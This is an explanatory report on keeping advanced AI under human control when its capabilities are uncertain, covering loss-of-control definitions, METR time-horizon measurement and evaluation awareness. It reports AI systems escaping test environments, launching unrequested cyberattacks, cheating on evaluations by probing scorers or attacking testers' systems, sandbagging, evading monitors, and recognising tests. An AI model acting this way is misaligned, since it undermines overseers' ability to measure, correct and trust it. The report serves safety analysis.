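# Human control of advanced AI when its capabilities are uncertain

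## What does controlling an AI system mean, and what is uncertain about it?

Human control of an AI system is the ability of people to direct it, limit what it does, correct it and stop it. Researchers and governments mostly discuss control of general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that handle many kinds of task. Their main concern is AI agents, which plan a series of steps towards a goal and carry them out with software tools, often with little human involvement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, traces worries about controlling AI back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing. Companies now give agents real work while knowing only roughly what the agents can do. Safeguards that work on a weak agent may fail on a more capable one, so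 people who misjudge an agent's ability are likely to also misjudge their control over it.

### Control and oversight

Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit its software. A permission limit blocks the agent from writing to the folder that holds the payment code, whether or not anyone is watching. This limit is a means of control. An engineer also checks the day's edits for mistakes each afternoon. This is oversight, which means watching and reviewing what a system does so that people can judge it and intervene.

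Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing. They define control as acting before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight finds and repairs failures afterwards or works at the level of policy and governance. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if some control is also in place. For example, an engineer who finds a bad edit by an AI agent needs a way to undo it and a way to suspend the agent before it makes another.

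A limit that people set in advance covers only what they foresaw. If an agent is barred from editing the payment folder, but a file outside that folder feeds numbers into the payment code, the agent can still break payments by changing that file. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits can replace human judgement entirely only where designers can describe the whole system and every situation in which the limits must apply. This is possible for a fuel injector pump but not for an agent with an open-ended job. Reviewing the agent's edits afterwards can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only if the reviewer understands the edits well enough to recognise a fault. By then, the faulty code may have been running for hours.

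The company could also hold back every edit until the engineer approves it, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". This can be called either control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector on an automated production line. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the line or as part of a larger system that controls its own output, without any difference in the factory itself. It matters more whether the person approving the work can exercise independent judgement, since some automated processes are designed so that the person only ticks a box.

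*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and intervening, with enough means to deal with whatever gets in the way. In the software company, the engineer senses by reading the agent's edits, decides by judging them, and intervenes with the undo button or the off switch. If the agent goes from forty edits a day to four thousand while the engineer still reads forty, sensing has failed, even though the agent has broken no rule and the permission limit still works. The company can still switch the agent off, which illustrates the paper's more general point that control exists at several levels and people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

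### Loss of control

"Loss of control" usually means something much worse than unread edits. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when at least one general-purpose system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". If the agent found a loophole into the payment folder and the company shut it down an hour later, the agent would have escaped a limit, but the episode would fall well short of this definition because the company regained control easily.

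It might meet other definitions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. They don't mention what recovery would require. They also summarise a US Senate bill of September 2025, S. 2938, whose definition includes systems that depart from established rules or operate beyond their intended scope, and the loophole seems to meet it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The word "reliably" means the definition also covers cases where people did stop the system but had no assurance that they could.

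Some disputes over whether loss of control has already happened are therefore disputes about the term. The Panel wrote its definition for a brief on an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. People stopped the incident, so it falls outside the strict definition, but whether it meets the Panel's is arguable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) keeps the strict definition because catastrophes call for a different kind of emergency response than lesser failures, and it treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate cases. The strict definition is also better for weighing evidence, because it distinguishes an agent breaking a rule from people being unable to regain control of it, and the evidence for the former is far stronger.

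Loss of control could be active or passive. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the measures that constrain it, for example by disabling monitoring, hiding what it has done or copying itself to computers that its operators do not run. In passive loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, broad adoption of AI leads people to rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they no longer exercise control, even though no system has resisted them. Their definition concerns whole societies, but both kinds of loss could also happen on a smaller scale in the software company. Active loss would begin with the agent rewriting the file that lists its own permissions, while passive loss would begin with the engineer approving edits without reading them. In the passive case, colleagues who understood the code would leave, and after two years nobody could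 run the product without the agent, so the company could not afford to switch it off even though the off switch still worked.

Active and passive loss of control call for different defences. Limits meant to prevent active loss have to withstand a system that is working around them. To prevent passive loss, an organisation needs people who keep the skill and authority to do without the system. Skill can fade fairly quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Loss of control can also start with a human decision, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

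### Capability, propensity and access

Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires three factors to be present together. The first is the capability to undermine control, where capability means what a system can do when it tries and is well equipped. The second is a propensity to use that capability, where propensity means what a system tends to do when free to choose among actions. The third is an environment that gives it the opportunity. This includes the system's access (an internet connection, cloud computing accounts, people it can message), its permissions (whether it may run code or spend money) and how critical the surrounding systems are, since an error in a power grid does more harm than one in a customer service chat.

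An AI system can have a capability without the propensity to use it as people intend, as an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe shows. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin in new levels, the agent went to the old location and ignored the coin. It could still find its way around, but it was not pursuing the goal its trainers intended. Researchers call a propensity to act against people's intentions "misalignment", and this is one way it arises.

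Suppose the software company's agent meets an error that it cannot fix with its own permissions, and an administrator's password is in an old file. The agent will misuse the password only if it is able to find and use it, it tends to take such shortcuts, and the password is still there and works. Control therefore depends on all three conditions, and the company can make up for uncertainty about one by securing another. For example, if it cannot tell how its agent behaves when stuck, it can still delete the password.

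That reassurance has limits, because a capable system may gain access that nobody gave it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents escaped a restricted test environment to reach the internet, according to the UN Panel's brief, quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The brief also distinguishes two kinds of failure. Mistakes that come from ignorance or chance tend to become rarer as a system improves, but actions that serve a goal in conflict with the user's intentions can become more effective because the system plans better. A company that upgrades its agent might therefore see fewer errors in review but face more danger from the few that remain.

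People can set an AI system's permissions directly, but they have to infer its capability and propensity from tests. Propensity is hard to test because it is a rate. If an agent oversteps its instructions an average of once in 10,000 actions and takes 10,000 actions a day, it will overstep about once a day. A test of 200 actions would miss the problem 98% of the time.

### Why "human level" is not one point

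There is no single "human level" of AI at which control becomes difficult, because AI abilities are uneven. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Leading systems of that period still struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Bengio and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". It was still jagged a year later, when a preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science among current abilities, and reliability and complex multi-step projects among the limitations. An average across these abilities would be a poor guide to how hard a system is to control, since an agent that cannot do housework may be very good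 at finding a hole in a permission system.

The phrase also doesn't specify which humans the system is compared with. A system can outdo novices but not working professionals, or most professionals but not the best expert or a team. The right comparison depends on the question. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The relevant comparison was between how far a beginner could get with the model and without it. An Olympiad medal compares a system with the strongest school-age mathematicians, so it doesn't measure how much the system would help a beginner in a laboratory.

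The person who matters most for control is the overseer. The company's engineer may be a competent programmer with two hours each afternoon to check an agent's work. The agent could be worse than the country's best programmers and still produce work that she cannot check in that time. Researchers call the difference in ability between a system and its overseer the capability gap. The gap would be smaller if a team of specialists had a week to check the same agent's work. A claim that a system has reached human level is therefore only as informative as its human baseline, the measured performance of particular people on the same tasks.

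### Three uncertainties

Even with the right comparison, people do not know exactly how capable a system is now. Testers always run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task (Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding"). A model that is poor at arithmetic may do well once its harness includes a calculator. Testers also differ in how hard they work at elicitation, which means drawing out a system's best performance. They can reword the instructions, improve the harness, train the model further on similar tasks or let it use more computing power on each answer. A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and they cannot tell which from the score alone. High scores can mislead too, for instance when the test questions were in the model's training data. For control, underestimating a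 system is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the company then designs its limits for a weaker agent than the one it has.

It is also uncertain whether test results hold in real use. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between the two an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Better elicitation would not have exposed this, because the benchmarks did not measure the behaviour that got worse. Similarly, testers may have tried the software company's agent on a tidy set of files with no forgotten password in it. Some systems can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

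It is also uncertain how far capability will advance before anyone tests again. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Suppose the best agents available to the company can handle tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the company retests once a year. With a doubling time of seven months, the figure at the next test would be about 26 hours, or a little over three working days. With a doubling time of four months, it would be 64 hours, or eight working days. A safeguard designed with only the slower growth in mind could be badly out of date by the next test if growth is faster.

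Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI capabilities all plausible between now and 2030. A system already in use can also become more capable through a better harness or further training, so a company that waits for the next model before testing again may wait too long.

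## How is AI capability measured against people, and how large is the error?

The best-known comparison between AI systems and people uses working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. From the results it estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A company deciding how much to let an agent do can interpret "four hours" more easily than a percentage on an exam. But the errors in these estimates are large, and largest for the most capable models.

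### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

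METR then runs each model on every task, six times in the current procedure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. This produces a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to the list, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use to predict yes-or-no outcomes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The step from one hour to two therefore counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. One way to write the curve is:

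P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives two numbers for each model: h, the 50% time horizon, and b, how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and P is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80%, or h divided by 4^(1/b).

The 50% and 80% points can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a b of about 0.58, a gentle slope. On this curve, the model would complete about a third of the tasks that take a person sixteen hours but fail a fifth of those that take 27 minutes. With a b of 2, its 80% horizon would have been about 2 hours 25 minutes.

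An employer who wants an agent to work alone probably needs a success rate above 80%. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, but this figure is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

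The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an overseer may have to review half a day's work that took the agent an hour. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and an agent can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew which tasks belonged to which group could concentrate her checks where they were needed, but she can't learn this from the time horizon.

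### How large the error is

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models had time horizons of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail.

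METR had the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026 with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 that January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. The upper end of the curve depends heavily on those 31, so a few successes or failures can move the 50% point by many hours. METR has few measured human times for tasks this long, so their lengths are also uncertain. When it added Mythos Preview, METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

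Measured human times are scarce partly because they are expensive to collect. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take a 40-hour working week would need 4,000 hours of specialist labour, or $600,000 at $150 an hour. Some of those people would fail the task, so their attempts would not produce a usable time.

The top of the Mythos Preview interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals nearly eleven months of progress. A company using the chart to plan its safeguards could therefore misjudge the agent it already has by that much.

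The published intervals also leave out part of the error, because METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in these times, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many experts fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

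This reanalysis is a blog post with mostly AI-written code, though the code is public. If it is right, researchers know how fast agents are improving on these tasks much better than they know how good the agents are. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

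### When a model cheats

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer (METR, 2026). The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs.

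| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task without cheating, and scoring it as a success credits the model with a solution it never produced. Discarding the runs avoids both errors but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest value is far outside the range the suite can measure.

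METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. The cheating is also evidence about control, because it shows that the model could find information the testers had meant to keep from it, whatever its true time horizon.

METR published a further update in November 2026. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),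 citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks give METR more chances to see a model fail, which it needs to fit the curve. But the lengths of the new tasks are at least partly estimates, so the human side of the comparison remains uncertain.

Models did less well on the new tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can do a week of checkable programming can apparently still be a poor judge of which work is worth doing.

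### Harnesses, faulty questions and weak baselines

The choice of harness can change a score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% in a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works from.

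The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, but the higher score matters more for control, because a tester who used only the standard harness would have concluded that people were still far ahead on these puzzles.

Many of a test's questions can also be faulty. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses the mark for a correct solution.

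Programming tests have a similar problem. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved everything correctly could therefore have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. These errors work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so no simple correction can recover the true score. The blogger thezvi also notes in *AI #196* that Epoch AI's reviews of common benchmarks, published in November 2026, found severe issues in some of them.

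A weak human baseline can make a sound test misleading. Suppose a developer recruits ten students, pays them a flat fee and gives them an hour for a test on which the model has no time limit. If the model wins, the result may reflect the students' motivation more than the model's knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to disclose the number of participants, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. It also asks them to report any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should, under the standard, explain why and justify whatever they use instead, such as expert judgement.

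METR discloses much of this information, but its baseline is still contested. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR drew its baseline from a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His objections are strong reasons not to read a time horizon as a share of someone's job. They weaken comparisons between models less, because every model faces the same tasks and the same human times.

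METR warns that its contractors lack the background knowledge of people who do this work every day. It compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its task lengths are probably overestimates for an expert. The software company's engineer, who has worked on the payment code for years, might finish an "eight-hour" task in a morning. So an agent with a time horizon of eight hours doesn't necessarily match her on work that takes her eight hours.

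### From test scores to practical effect

Even an accurate score may not show how much difference an AI system makes in practice. Language models were already doing well on written biology tests when researchers tested what novices could do with them in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or ordinary internet resources. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from genetic material.

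In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the model group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in a beginner's chance of success to more than a doubling.

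High test scores might not carry over to the laboratory. On a test, the model is given a precise question, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately to the model and then carry out the advice by hand. Even if the model's answer is correct, the experiment may still fail if her technique is poor.

Long procedures also make practical effects hard to detect. If a procedure has five steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of succeeding at each, she has about an 8% chance of finishing. Raising her chance at each step to 70% would roughly double that, to about 17%, but a trial in which only nine people finished would probably miss the difference.

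The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, within its wide interval, but it cannot settle the matter for current ones. METR's figure for software tasks has risen from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. Software results are a poor guide to laboratory work, but it would be rash to assume that models' practical help in biology has stayed the same while their other abilities grew so much. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Developers still rely largely on tests. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability and reports that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

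Companies have begun to publish results from their own daily AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

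These figures put the 50% point for real research tasks at around two or three hours, while METR's tests suggest about a week. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the real-world horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague instructions and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

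Part of this gap comes from the human comparison. Naam notes that an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster than the people whose work METR measures. Even if that were always true, a gap of three or four times would remain. Real tasks are also messier than test tasks, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

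Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the real-world success rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed, as the Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The real-world rate is the better guide to how much of an agent's output needs correcting. The benchmark may be more relevant to judging what an agent might do if it worked around its limits, because it is closer to what the agent can do when well equipped.

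### Five domains compared

The human comparison differs so much between domains that no common scale exists. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to extend the time horizon to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels.

In cybersecurity, some important results have no human comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks took place in simulation, and the testers had not asked for them or included the targets in the task. The rate therefore depends on both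 the model's capability and its propensity to attack. In runs without an attack, the model may have been unable to carry one out or may never have tried, so it could be capable of the attack in far more than 29.2% of runs.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, QbitAI reported in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Attention has moved to unsolved problems. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If the proof stands, it would exceed any human baseline on that problem, but one success doesn't show how often the system fails on others.

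The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one attempt to compare people and AI agents at AI research by cost, using a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. It found that the budget at which people became better value than an agent ranged from $0 to $3,300 across six models. The human figure is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.

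Another approach is to measure a whole company. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

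| Domain | Human comparison | Latest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Professionals new to the code, whom METR times | GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal | Few long tasks with measured human times |
| Cyber | None in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation | GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs | Mixes capability with propensity |
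| Biology | Novices with ordinary internet resources | 5.2% finished with language models, 6.6% without | Models from mid-2025; only nine people finished |
| Mathematics | Problems that mathematicians set at research level | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Too easy for the best models |
| AI research | Estimated human time for real tasks at OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |

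AI's strongest results are in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily verified answers. Automatic checks also give a human overseer some help, since she can run the tests or have a computer verify the proof. She has to rely on her own judgement when an agent proposes a research direction or a security policy, and there is much less evidence of how the agent compares with her in that kind of work.

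## Can a test be trusted when the system may recognise it?

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If the model completes a task without cheating, it has the capability. If it fails, testers can conclude that it lacks the capability only if it wasn't deliberately underperforming and had a good harness and enough computing power. Many models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than in real use.

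### What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose the software company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent could break out of its permission limits, so it tests the agent. An agent without the ability always fails, and an agent with it fails 5% of the time through bad luck. If the company's agent fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to about 5%. But if a poor harness or deliberate underperformance would make an able agent fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 33%. Repeating the test helps little if the same cause affects every attempt.

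Suppose an agent without the ability would pass 10% of the time by cheating. After a pass, the chance that the agent has the ability would then rise to about 90%, whereas without cheating a pass would have settled the question. Failing an agent that has the capability is the worse mistake when the capability is dangerous, but for a useful capability a false pass may be worse, because the company could give the agent work it cannot do.

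### Cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat in its cyber tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network and may attack only certain systems. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a second language model read each run and looked for steps that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a lot.

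Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system they were running on or probed the scoring software. AISI had misconfigured one task so that nobody could solve it, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A pass on that task would not have been evidence of the skill it was meant to measure.

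Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reviewing transcripts takes time, which outside testers often lack before a release.

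A few compromised answers distort a score less when it is based on many tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a large set of web research questions. When Anthropic reran those questions without the leaked answers, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on a few long tasks, so the way cheating was counted changed it far more.

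### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Someone could train or instruct a system to sandbag, or it could start doing so without instruction, for instance if high scores led to restrictions that interfered with its goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to underperform, it could do so without the monitors built to detect this catching it. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. The findings are evidence that Astra can evade monitors, but they don't show that it tends to underperform on its own.

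GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse than earlier models on some biology tests, and thezvi worried that they might have recognised the tests or underperformed. Refusals could also explain the lower scores, because developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that refusals can make scores understate ability. Chance is another possible explanation for a drop this small.

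Testers can also cause a false failure by spending too little. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For now, the evidence for these ordinary causes is better than the evidence for models hiding dangerous abilities unprompted. The ordinary causes are also easier to fix, because a model that is not working against the testers will usually do better with more resources.

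### How often models recognise tests

Recognition rates depend heavily on the test and on how researchers measure them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, both looked for mentions of being tested in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting Warnings" with how they behaved in similar situations in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure that Anthropic used. An investigator with access to the model's internal workings looks for signs that it recognises the test, and a judge scores how clearly these signs connect to a choice the model makes.

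| Model | Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Six OpenAI models | "Respecting Warnings" test | Written reasoning | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Similar situations in real use | Written reasoning | 4.6% to 23.5% |
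| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

Every case in the real-use row is a mistake, because no test was taking place. A model that misclassifies real use as a test may act less carefully when its actions have real consequences.

Test recognition is becoming more common. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Apollo found stated recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same level of effort. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near US levels within a few months. Recognition can increase without developers aiming for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight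 increased while OpenAI was training o3 and newer models to be more capable.

Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in six openly available models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. From these, they could tell a test prompt from an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognition, and the signal in the activations barely predicted which answers did.

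One explanation is that models often recognise tests without saying so. Another is that the signal partly reflects differences in style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chats. But when the researchers strengthened the signal, models mentioned being tested more often, so the signal has some connection to recognition. All six models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

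### Whether recognition changes behaviour

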